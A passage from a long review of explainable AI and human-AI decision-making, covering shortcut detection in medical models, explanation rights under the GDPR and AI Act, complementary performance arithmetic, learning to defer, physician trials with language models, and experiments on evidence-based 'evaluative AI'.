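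Cinà and colleagues worry most about control. They fear that doctors who merely carry out the recommendations of validated systems will lose the ability to oversee those systems, and that care will become dehumanising. They accept that heatmaps leave doctors guessing, but point out that entries in a health record, such as a glucose level, have a clear meaning. If an explanation indicates that the model treated a worrying test result as harmless, the doctor can distrust the prediction for that patient. Doctors who report such cases might also uncover a fault that affects many other patients.

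This hypothesis is reasonable, but the article is a commentary with no new data, and one of its four authors also worked part-time for Pacmed, a medical AI company, during the research. The experiments on decision-making give the hypothesis mixed support. Heatmaps helped the Siemens factory workers overrule wrong predictions, but a readable formula made people worse at correcting apartment prices. These experiments were also short. A study of control would have to follow doctors for months and record whether those with explanations find more faults.

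*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* similarly argues that even approximate explanations can improve doctors' working understanding of a system, make doctors and AI more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions. These are separate claims. For example, a doctor can give a patient a persuasive justification unrelated to what the model computed. The editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* therefore asks researchers for separate evidence of accuracy, faithfulness, users' understanding and benefit to patients.

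How much an explanation matters may also depend on who makes the final decision. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

### Finding shortcuts

Explanations and testing can work together when a model has learned a shortcut, a pattern that predicts well in the available data but for the wrong reason. In a well-known case, models trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Patients with asthma did die less often in those records, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved lives. A hospital that used such a model to decide which patients could safely go home would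 have sent home some of those who most needed treatment.

Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, since patients with asthma survived there too. The shortcut would even have improved the model's score. Researchers noticed the problem because one of the models was a set of rules that people could read. Rich Caruana and colleagues, who described the case in 2015, preferred a readable model in which they could correct how asthma was handled, although a neural network was more accurate.

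London argues instead that the prediction was correct about who would die under normal care, and became dangerous only when someone used it to decide who needed care, a task for which nobody had validated it. London is right that reading the rule is not enough, because the reader also has to know how hospitals treat asthma. But a trial of the actual decision would have had to send patients with asthma home to expose the danger, whereas reading the rule put nobody at risk.

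Developers of image classifiers could combine the two approaches in a similar way:

1. They look through explanations of many predictions and notice, for example, that the network often highlights a marker at the edge of the X-ray.
2. They add the marker to some images, remove it from others, and measure how the predictions change.
3. They test the network at a hospital that doesn't use such markers.

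The explanation only has to suggest what to test, so it can be partly wrong, but it does have to draw attention to the shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) found in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that explanations often fail to do this. They planted artificial signals in training images and confirmed that the resulting models relied on them. They then tested whether three kinds of explanation would reveal the signal to someone who didn't know what it was: feature attributions, rankings of the most influential training images, and concept activation, which measures how a network responds to a concept the user has chosen.

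None of these methods worked well when the user didn't know the signal in advance, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Concept activation is at a disadvantage here because the user has to think of the right concept first. Feature attributions could also make a model appear to rely on a planted signal when it didn't. A follow-up test can catch such false alarms, but people only test for shortcuts they already suspect.

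Cardozo and Islas Montero, in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that some explanations do contain information about unknown shortcuts, though often in a form that people can't perceive. Software may therefore be able to find shortcuts that a person looking at heatmaps would miss. For now, a reassuring explanation is poor evidence that a model has no shortcuts. Afroogh and colleagues mention sepsis prediction models that doctors relied on too much because of the explanations they gave. The models turned out to detect patterns in the hospital's workflow instead of signs of the disease.

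### When an average is no answer

Even a well-tested system can leave the people it affects with unanswered questions about their own cases. A refused loan applicant who learns that the bank's model is right 92% of the time still doesn't know whether it was right about her or what she could do about the refusal.

Holm discusses a medical example by Bjerring and Busch. An AI recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed, and she wants to know why this is better than the alternatives. If her doctor can only say that the system is accurate, she can't weigh the recommendation against what matters to her. Holm concludes that validation is not enough when doctor and patient are supposed to decide together. But a list of influential features would not help her much either. She needs to know how patients like her have fared after each treatment, which is evidence about the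 treatments rather than the model.

Leonelli considers a decision contestable if someone who wants to challenge it can examine the reasoning behind it, identify a specific point of disagreement, and base the challenge on that point. He argues that LIME and SHAP can't make a decision contestable, because anyone who disputes their explanations is disputing an approximation of the model.

This is true of some challenges but not all. What an applicant needs depends on what she thinks went wrong:

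| Possible complaint | Evidence she needs |
|---|---|
| The bank had the wrong income on file | The data it used about her |
| The model discriminates | Its decisions about many people, or about the same application with one detail changed |
| The bank applied an unreasonable rule | A faithful account of the rule |
| Nobody considered her circumstances | A record of who decided and how |

Only the complaint about the rule requires a faithful explanation of the model's reasoning. Testing is the best way to support a complaint about discrimination, if the complainant or her representative can see the results.

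### From a counterfactual to a loan

A rejected applicant who would rather get the loan than dispute the refusal needs recourse, a realistic way to change the outcome. A counterfactual explanation may suggest one by identifying a change to the application that would have led the model to approve it, and the bank can check this by running the model again. But a true counterfactual can still be bad advice, because changing one feature in real life may change others.

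Suppose that a bank's score is

income in thousands + 2 × years in current job,

and that it lends to people who score at least 60. An applicant earns 44,000 and has been in her job for six years, so she scores 44 + 12 = 56. The bank tells her, correctly, that an income of 48,000 would have been enough. She finds a new job at that salary and applies again. Her years in the job have fallen to zero, so she now scores 48. If she had stayed where she was for two more years without a raise, she would have reached 60.

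A search for recourse therefore has to find the easiest action the applicant can take, rather than the smallest change to the form, and work out everything that action would change. This requires causal knowledge that the model usually doesn't contain. The bank could also replace its model before the applicant applies again, so its advice is reliable only if the bank promises to honour it for a set period.

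### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that software makes without human involvement if they have legal or similarly serious effects (Article 22). When such decisions are allowed, people can generally demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Only a recital, a non-binding introductory passage, mentions a right to an explanation of the individual decision, so lawyers long disagreed about whether the GDPR contains such a right.

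The EU Court of Justice largely settled this in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract for ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that Article 15 entitles people to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. But it may be enough to tell people to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result, a kind of counterfactual explanation. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

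Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that people make based on an AI's output. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring and hiring. If a decision significantly affects someone and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, the organisation using the system must explain the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already gives them a right to an explanation.

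The starting date for the right in Article 86 is less clear than it was. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the duties for the listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a separate chapter on enforcement, which suggests that it kept the earlier date. A company might still argue that no system counts as high-risk until the high-risk rules apply, so people may be unable to rely on this right before December 2027.

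Some national laws are more specific. In the United States, lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the refusal and cannot just say that their credit score was too low. In France, public bodies must disclose on request the data and parameters that an algorithm used in someone's case and, where appropriate, how they were weighted. This applies even if an official made the final decision.

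Leonelli objects that legal rights to an explanation are weak because they don't require the explanation to be faithful to the model. This is a fair criticism of Article 86. A bank could truthfully describe the role of its AI and list the main points its loan officer considered without revealing what determined the score. The criticism applies less to the GDPR since the 2025 judgment, because a company that must describe the principles it actually applied can't lawfully substitute an invented reason. If the company gives a counterfactual explanation, an authority with access to the model can enter the changed data and check whether the decision changes.

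Enforcement remains difficult because the company usually chooses the explanation and the applicant can't see the model. As the disguised models showed, a company can also manipulate LIME and SHAP explanations. An applicant who receives a false but plausible reason may never complain, so authorities would have to test some explanations without waiting for a complaint.

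## When can a person and an AI together do better than either alone?

The GDPR's right to human intervention assumes that a person can improve on an automated decision. Experiments only partly support this. People with an AI usually do better than people alone but, on average, worse than whichever of the person or the AI does better alone. Simple arithmetic shows why some teams can still outperform both the person and the AI while others can't.

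### One hundred scans

Suppose that an AI judges whether scans show a tumour and is right 85% of the time, while a doctor is right 75% of the time. If their errors are independent, the doctor is as likely to be right about the scans the AI gets wrong as about any others. On average, 100 scans then divide like this:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 63.75 | 21.25 |
| AI wrong | 11.25 | 3.75 |

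At least one of them is right about 96.25 scans, so that is the most they can get right by choosing between their two answers. But if the doctor also misjudges every scan that the AI misjudges, the most they can get right is 85, which the AI achieves alone. An explanation can't help her choose the right answer if neither of them has given it.

Even if their errors are independent, the doctor may add nothing to the AI's accuracy. She and the AI disagree on 32.5 scans, and the AI is right on 21.25 of these, or 65%. If she knows only this, she does best by siding with the AI every time, and the team scores 85% again.

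To do better, she needs a cue that the AI is likely to be wrong. In every 100 scans, she disagrees with the AI on 11.25 that it gets wrong and 21.25 that it gets right. Suppose that 60% of the first group are blurred, compared with 20% of the second. If she overrules the AI only on blurred scans, she corrects 6.75 errors and spoils 4.25 right answers, which raises the team's accuracy to 87.5%. A cue is worth following here only if it is at least 1.9 times as common in the first group as in the second (21.25 divided by 11.25).

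A person and an AI can achieve complementary performance only if the person knows or can do something the AI can't, so that their errors differ. They also need a usable cue for when the AI is likely to be wrong, and a rule for who decides when they disagree.

Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment with two tasks that shows how much it matters to have a cue for when to trust the AI. The AI was right 73% of the time in both tasks. People classified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. When they judged whether hotel reviews were fake, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy it. If the errors were independent, the person or the AI was right about 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews, so there was room for a gain in both tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better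 at judging when to trust the AI.

Their meta-analysis fits this idea. The combination beat both people alone and the AI alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

### Sharing evidence

A person and an AI can do better by combining their evidence than by choosing between their separate answers. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rare disease that doctors treat only if it is probable enough. Suppose that one patient in 1,000 has the disease and that doctors treat when the probability exceeds 50%. The AI finds a pattern in the laboratory results that multiplies the odds by 50, which raises the probability to about 5%. The doctor notices something at the bedside that is independent of the laboratory results and also multiplies the odds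 by 50. Neither finding would justify treatment by itself, but together they raise the probability to about 71%, which is above the threshold.

This calculation goes wrong if the person and the AI have relied on the same evidence. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and a blood test then multiplies the odds by four, raising the probability to 80%. The doctor works this out and sees that the AI also estimates 80%. If she treats its estimate as independent confirmation, she arrives at 94%, although the AI has only used the same test. Amin and colleagues call this correlation neglect. More information never leaves an ideal reasoner worse off, but a person who counts evidence twice can make worse decisions with an AI than without one.

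### Confidence and prediction sets

The most obvious cue is the AI's own confidence. An AI is calibrated if it is right in 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence, and likewise for every other confidence level. Suppose the AI in the example is 99% confident about 60 scans and 64% confident about the other 40. If it is calibrated, it gets 85 scans right on average, as before. If the doctor is right 75% of the time in both groups, she can take over the 40 uncertain scans and leave the rest to the AI, which raises the team's average to 89.4 correct scans.

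This plan backfires if the same scans are hard for both. The doctor might be right about 85% of the 60 easy scans and 60% of the 40 hard ones, which is still 75% overall. Giving her the hard scans would reduce the team's score to 83.4, less than the AI's alone. The team therefore needs to know both how confident the AI is and how well the doctor does on the same scans. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mentions a proposal to calibrate the AI's confidence while also taking account of the person's own. Simply displaying confidence does not seem to be enough, since it made no significant difference in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis.

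A prediction set expresses uncertainty as a list of possible answers. To build sets that contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time, a developer takes these steps:

1. The developer runs the model on patients whose diagnosis is known and whose records played no part in training.
2. For each patient, the developer notes the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis.
3. The developer finds the cut-off that 90% of these probabilities reach.
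4. For a new patient, the software lists every diagnosis whose probability reaches the cut-off.

A list with one entry suggests a clear case, while a list of four is a sign that the doctor should look for more evidence. For a yes-or-no question, a list containing both answers only marks the case as uncertain. The hospital can also require the doctor to choose from the list. This prevents the doctor from choosing a wrong diagnosis outside the list, but it also rules out the right one for the one patient in ten whose diagnosis is missing.

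The 90% holds only if new patients resemble the earlier ones. It is also an average, so the lists may be much less reliable for some groups of patients.

### Letting software choose who decides

In learning to defer, software decides which cases go to a person. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier h, which gives an answer, together with a rejector r, which either keeps a case (r = 0) or passes it to an expert (r = 1). If y is the right answer and m the expert's answer, they want to minimise the average of

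[h(x) ≠ y] × [r(x) = 0] + [m ≠ y] × [r(x) = 1],

where each bracket counts as 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The sum counts the classifier's mistakes on the cases it keeps and the expert's mistakes on the cases it passes on. The best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right about such a case as the classifier. Because this count is hard to minimise directly, Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the possible answers and, in training, reward the network for choosing it on cases the expert got right.

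They train both parts together because a classifier with little data or capacity can't learn everything and should concentrate on the cases the expert gets wrong. In one test with ten kinds of picture, a simulated expert recognised five kinds perfectly and guessed at the rest. With 2,000 training images, joint training got 70.1% of answers right, compared with 62.3% for training separate models of the classifier's and the expert's confidence and choosing the more confident of the two.

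A more realistic test simulated an average person by drawing from labels that real people had given the pictures. This simulated person was right 95.2% of the time and the team 96.3%, a modest gain. The classifier labeled about half of the pictures itself and was right on about 99.2% of those, so the person had only about half as many to label.

Deferral can make a system less fair even if the expert is fair. Mozannar and Sontag tested ways of detecting offensive or hateful tweets. A classifier alone wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, by about 23 percentage points. The gap was 3 points for a simulated expert alone, but 45 when the more confident of the two decided. Their own method did not do significantly better. An auditor who had tested the classifier and the expert separately would have missed the 45-point gap.

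The experts in these tests were simulated and always behaved the same way. A real doctor who receives only difficult scans may tire, or lose her sense of what an ordinary scan looks like. She also never sees the cases where the AI is confidently wrong. And because the classifier hands over the case without its evidence, the two can't combine what they know, as in the example of the rare disease. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites later methods that deal with some practical problems, such as working with several experts, missing records of their answers and limits on their workload.

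### The ideal decision-maker

To find out why a team falls short, researchers need to know how well it could have done. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu, Hullman and colleagues, 2024) provides a benchmark for this. The benchmark is an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both the person's and the AI's answers, knows how often each is right in such cases, and always picks the one more likely to be right. Real teams that choose between the two answers can't expect to do better.

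In the scan example, an ideal decision-maker whose only cue is blurring overrules the AI on 11 scans and scores 87.5%. Another doctor might also overrule the AI on 11 scans, but pick them at random from the ones where she and the AI disagree. She would score only about 81.6%, even though she relies on the AI as often as she should. Guo and colleagues call this difference a discrimination loss, because she fails to tell when the AI is right and when it is wrong. A reliance loss comes from accepting the AI's answers too often or too rarely overall.

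They applied the benchmark to Bansal and colleagues' experiment with law school questions. The teams outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. People accepted the AI's answers too often, but this caused little of the loss. Most of it came from misjudging which answers to accept. Telling people to trust the AI less would therefore not have helped much, and an explanation would have had to help them judge each answer.

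In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, even an ideal decision-maker would have done barely better than the AI alone. Whatever explanations the experiment tested, it could therefore hardly have shown a person and the AI together doing better than either alone.

The benchmark is harder to calculate when every case is different, as with law questions or reviews. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treat the observed results as complete information, which overstates how well the ideal decision-maker could do. They reached the same conclusions when they grouped similar cases, but the exact size of the possible gain remains uncertain.

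### Measuring what the other side doesn't know

The 2025 paper extends the benchmark to ask how much a piece of information would add to decisions someone has already made. Let R(D) be the ideal decision-maker's expected score when it sees only the decisions D, and R(D, V) its score when it also sees the information V. The value that V adds is

R(D, V) − R(D).

If D stands for doctors' decisions and V for an AI's predictions, the result shows how much information the AI could add to the doctors' decisions. Swapping D and V shows how much the doctors could add to the AI's predictions. A hospital could calculate both from past cases before buying the system. In a demonstration with chest X-rays, radiologists' reports and the predictions of each of the five models tested contained information that the other lacked.

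A second demonstration, on detecting deepfake videos, shows that people can fail to use much of the information an AI gives them. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information, and people's own decisions contained about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their decisions still contained only about 30%. The analysis also suggested that people had overlooked flickering faces, which would have added more information to their decisions than to the AI's.

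Guo and colleagues then tested whether such measurements can improve explanations. They asked 421 people to estimate the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with an AI. They labeled two of the six features "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so that people couldn't interpret them. One AI used all six features and the other used only the four that people understood, but both were about equally accurate. Some participants saw SHAP values, and some of this group also saw highlights on the features that helped the AI add the most to what people usually know.

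With the AI that used all six features, people's average error fell by 6.9 percentage points when they saw the highlights, 5.9 with SHAP alone and 6.0 with no explanation. With the other AI, the reduction with highlights was only 5.3 points. The benefit of about one point is small, and the researchers had made sure that one AI had information people lacked. But the comparison suggests that SHAP so often fails to help partly because it shows what influenced the prediction, including much that the user has already taken into account.

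The method requires records of what people decided without the AI and what turned out to be right. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), which presents an earlier version of the approach, acknowledges that it can only analyse how recorded information combines. If a doctor notices that a patient looks frightened but doesn't record it, this enters the calculation only through her decision.

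### Learning from results

People can find cues for themselves if they learn which of the AI's answers were wrong, but few experiments let them. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants were told the right answers during the task. The typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases. A doctor who works with the same system every day has far more opportunity to learn its weaknesses.

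The team compared each combination with the better of its two members, again using Hedges' g:

| | No feedback | Feedback | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 | 0.12 | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| With explanations | −0.31 | 0.30 | 0.60 (0 to 0.94) |

Feedback made no clear difference when there were no explanations. When people got explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from results how reliable the AI is. This is plausible, because people can learn little from a highlighted word if they have never seen which highlights go with mistakes.

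The evidence is weak. Only 24 comparisons combined explanations with feedback, and their average effect of 0.30 could easily be due to chance. No study assigned some participants to receive feedback and others not, so the studies that gave feedback may differ from the rest in other ways. Bansal and colleagues' study is one of the ten, and its AI was about as accurate as people, which favours complementary performance with or without feedback. Berger and colleagues checked the factors in the original meta-analysis one at a time, and the direction of the effect stayed the same, but only an experiment that varies feedback can establish whether feedback causes the effect.

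Feedback is also hardest to get for some of the most important decisions, such as bail and lending. Hospital doctors can get it more easily when a later test confirms or rules out their diagnosis, provided that someone tells them the result.

### Doctors with chatbots

The best recent tests of people working with language models come from medicine. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those with only their usual resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

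A later trial tested 92 physicians on decisions about treatment and further tests. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews this research, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and again they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

*A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* examined chat logs from two such trials. Some physicians pasted in the whole case, while others pasted parts, wrote a summary or typed short queries. No approach led to higher scores than the others, so the difficulty may lie more in how physicians prompted the chatbot or what they did with its answers than in important details they left out.

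In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tried to organise the collaboration better. The AI and the clinician each assessed the case independently, and the AI then wrote a synthesis that commented on each point of agreement and disagreement. The 70 clinicians were right 85% of the time if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone was right 90% of the time. Neither workflow's accuracy differed significantly from the AI's, but the trial gives no sign that clinicians working with the AI did better than the AI alone.

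Physicians also fail to take much of the good advice AI gives them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions with and without a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with it. When their own answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they adopted the AI's answer only 64% of the time. Changes for the better outnumbered changes for the worse by nearly five to one. The physicians also judged whether the sources the AI cited supported its answer, and the answers they judged to be supported were right significantly more often. Checking the sources may therefore help doctors judge whether an answer is right without an explanation of how the model works.

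These trials are weaker evidence about clinical practice than their scores suggest. A written case gives the doctor and the AI the same information, which removes much of what a doctor could add by examining the patient. It also makes the AI look more capable than it is, because someone has already examined the patient, decided what mattered and written it down.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested a language model in routine care in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). Their trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan facilities, where some of the clinical officers had help from the model, and counted treatment failures within 14 days. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told epocrates, a medical reference service, that the technology appears safe and improves aspects of clinical decisions, but that turning this into measurable benefit for patients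 is much harder. Detecting a modest benefit in such a setting would take more than 100,000 patients. The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show whether officers using the AI did better than the AI would have done by itself.

### Centaurs

Herrera connects explainable AI with two popular ideas about partnership, the human-algorithm centaur and co-intelligence. "Centaur" comes from chess, where people began to compete with computer assistance in the 1990s. It now describes systems that combine a person's intuition with an algorithm's calculations. Ethan Mollick's 2024 book *Co-Intelligence* popularised "co-intelligence", which means working with AI much as one works with a colleague.

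*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) traces the idea back to J. C. R. Licklider, who proposed a "man-computer symbiosis" in 1960. Licklider wanted people to set the goals, form hypotheses and evaluate the results, while computers did the routine work needed to prepare for decisions. In most experiments on AI advice, by contrast, the AI proposes a complete answer and the person accepts or rejects it.

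Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI beforehand. On average, these combinations did better than either the person or the AI alone (g = 0.22), but the estimate is far too uncertain to rely on. Combinations did better in creative tasks such as writing or making images (g = 0.19) than in choosing between given options (g = −0.27), though the gain in creative tasks was not significant by itself. So a person and an AI may work well together when each does what it is better at, and are less likely to when both do the same job and one does it worse.

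This problem gets worse as the AI's lead over the person grows. In the next table, the doctor from the first example stays at 75% accuracy, her errors are still independent of the AI's, and only the AI improves. She still overrules it on blurred scans. When the two disagree, blurred scans are still three times as common among the AI's errors as among its right answers.

| AI's accuracy | Most she could add | AI right when they disagree | Team's accuracy |
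|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 18.75 points | 50% | 82.5% |
| 85% | 11.25 points | 65% | 87.5% |
| 95% | 3.75 points | 86% | 92.5% |
| 99% | 0.75 points | 97% | 94.5% |

A doctor's habit of overruling the AI that gains 2.5 points when the AI is right 85% of the time loses 2.5 points when the AI is right 95% of the time. The more accurate AI makes so few errors that most of the answers she overrules are right, even though her judgment is no worse. To improve on it, she would need a much more reliable cue for spotting its errors or would have to overrule it much less often.

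Amin and colleagues reach a similar result in their mathematical model, where the outcome depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. If the overlap is small, the team does best until the AI is good enough to do better alone. If it is moderate, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, a better one makes the team the best choice, and a very good one should decide alone. If it is large, the team is never the best choice, and the person should decide alone until the AI is good enough to take over.

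The model assumes that people keep counting shared evidence twice even as they gain experience. If they learn to combine evidence better, the team remains the best choice for longer. People may also keep access to information that the AI can't get, such as what a doctor learns by examining a patient. But once the doctor types her observations into the system, the AI can use them too, and she may then contribute more by noticing things than by making the final decision.

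## Does it help to give evidence for each option instead of a recommendation?

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) attributes many of the disappointing results on explanations to giving people a finished answer to accept or reject. He proposes "evaluative AI", which gives people evidence for and against each option, usually without a recommendation. The person decides which options to consider, uses the AI to help evaluate them, and makes the final judgement.

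### Bluster and Prudence

Miller illustrates the difference with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you have in mind and lists the points for and against it, but hardly ever offers an opinion. In a survey during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

Most explainable AI resembles Bluster. If it recommends a diagnosis of melanoma, it gives the evidence for melanoma and against the alternatives. A doctor who suspects a harmless mole gets no evidence for a mole or against melanoma. Miller argues that this encourages people to fixate on one hypothesis, looking for support for it and neglecting the others. Some fixate on the AI's answer and accept it when it is wrong, while others fixate on their own and reject the AI's when it is right.

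Evaluative AI follows a theory of how people reason from observations to causes. According to the philosopher Charles Peirce, someone who notices something surprising thinks of possible causes, looks for evidence that makes each more or less plausible, and settles on one until new evidence turns up. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues found that experts use intuition to narrow the options to a few, then check these one by one. A doctor who sees an odd spot on a patient's skin wants to explain the spot, but an ordinary AI explanation is about why the software's output was "melanoma".

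Evidence against an option seems to be especially useful. In a 2003 study by Rudolph, which Miller cites, trainee anaesthetists who fixated on their first idea did badly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best trainees settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it.

Miller sketches a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights the three most likely of seven possible diseases without recommending one. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool lists the lesion's colour, location on the back, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for this diagnosis. It lists the asymmetric shape, the itching and a recent change of colour as evidence against it. The doctor can then look at the evidence for another disease.

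Miller would keep recommendations for decisions that are made at scale, have low stakes, or must be made quickly. Evaluative AI suits rarer and more important decisions, where the person deciding is accountable and has time to explore the options. Even then, he suggests, a tool could show nothing until the person's choice conflicts strongly with the model's output, and then show the options that the model rates highest.

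### Weight of evidence

To list evidence for and against an option, a tool needs a way to measure it. David Alvarez Melis and colleagues proposed in 2021 that explanations of machine-learning models should use the weight of evidence, a measure from the work of the statistician I. J. Good. For a hypothesis h and an observation x, it is

woe = ln [ P(x if h is true) / P(x if h is false) ].

A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero means that the observation makes no difference. Suppose a doctor wonders whether a lesion is a carcinoma and makes two observations:

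| Observation | Probability if carcinoma | Probability if not | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| It sometimes bleeds | 0.6 | 0.2 | ln 3 = 1.10 |
| It itches | 0.3 | 0.5 | ln 0.6 = −0.51 |

Suppose the odds of a carcinoma were 1 to 2 beforehand, a probability of 33%. The weights add up to 0.59, which multiplies the odds by e^0.59, or 1.8. The new odds are 0.9 to 1, a probability of about 47%. Someone who sees only the 47% can't tell whether the evidence was weak or whether strong signs pointed in opposite directions. The weights show which it was. They also show how much depends on the bleeding, so the doctor can ask the patient about it again.

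Adding the weights is correct only if the observations are independent, both among patients with a carcinoma and among patients without one. Suppose the software also records scabs, and that all bleeding lesions have a scab and no others do. The scab then adds no information. Counting the bleeding once gives odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60%. If the software counts the scab as separate evidence with its own weight of 1.10, the odds rise to 4.5 to 1, or 82%. A doctor makes the same mistake by treating an AI's estimate as independent confirmation when both relied on the same blood test. Evidence often overlaps in real data. For example, a well-built house is also likely to have a good kitchen. When there are three or more options, the sum is only approximate even without overlap, because "not a carcinoma" then covers several diseases.

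### Estimating house prices

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, compared evidence for every option with a conventional recommendation. They asked 302 people online to judge whether the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, were low, medium or high. Everyone saw six features of each house, including its age, location and quality of construction. A simple model that treats the features as independent supplied one of three kinds of help:

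- 102 people saw the model's prediction and the weights of evidence for it.
- 99 people saw the same weights, but not the prediction or which price range the weights referred to. Other researchers had used this design to make people think before they accept advice.
- 101 people saw the weights for all three price ranges, but no prediction.

Participants also estimated how likely each price range was. For each answer, the Brier score squares the difference between the person's confidence and 1 if the answer was right, or 0 if it was wrong, and then averages these squares. Lower scores are better. Since two of the groups could not see the model's prediction, over-reliance here means giving the same answer as the model when the model was wrong, and under-reliance means giving a different answer when the model was right.

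| | Prediction with evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence for every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Total time (minutes) | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

Over-reliance fell by about the same amount in both groups that did not see the prediction, so hiding the prediction was probably enough to reduce it. But people who saw only the evidence for the hidden prediction disagreed with the model on 41% of the houses it got right. They often ignored the evidence, apparently because they couldn't tell which price range it supported. Showing the evidence for every range prevented much of this disagreement. It also led to significantly better Brier scores than either alternative, and took no longer.

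The improvement was small. Someone who was 50% confident in every answer would have scored 0.25, better than the average in any of the three groups. One reason is that the researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about six of the 12, and didn't tell the participants.

That choice also favours evaluative AI. People who saw evidence for every option agreed with wrong predictions 20.6 percentage points less often than people who saw the prediction, but they also agreed with right ones 6.6 points less often. If these rates held for a more accurate model, showing the prediction would lead to more right answers once the model was right more than about 76% of the time. The true threshold is probably lower, because this calculation assumes that everyone who disagreed with a wrong prediction chose the right price range.

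In a second experiment, Le and colleagues asked another 95 people to explain their answers in writing. People who saw evidence for every option mentioned the evidence more often than the other groups did. Some also noticed that the evidence for two price ranges was about equally strong, and then fell back on the features they considered most important. The recommendation had not made people aware of this kind of uncertainty.

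### A test with less success

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit. Participants saw 20 characteristics of each of four people and estimated the probability that the person earned more than the median income. One group worked without AI. Each of the other groups got a recommendation, evidence for and against, both, or two buttons that revealed the evidence. The buttons came closest to Miller's proposal, because he wants people to control which evidence they look at and when. The buttons did not lead to significantly better decisions, and participants engaged only superficially with the evidence.

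The two experiments differ in so many ways that it is hard to say what caused the different results. Kornowicz took the evidence from SHAP values instead of weights of evidence, and hid it until people asked for it. He also used four cases instead of 12, with a bonus of up to £6, because Miller's proposal is meant for rare and important decisions. There were only two possible answers, so evidence that someone earns more than the median was also evidence against their earning less, and participants had no other option to explore.

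Kornowicz's design has one advantage over Le's because it includes a group that worked without AI. Le and colleagues can show that one kind of help was better than another, but not that any kind was better than no help.

### Equal scores, different errors

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for effects that an overall score would miss. Their 290 participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present among them. The puzzles contained misleading words. Five groups had different kinds of help, which the researchers had generated with GPT-4 so that it was right 70% of the time:

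1. no AI
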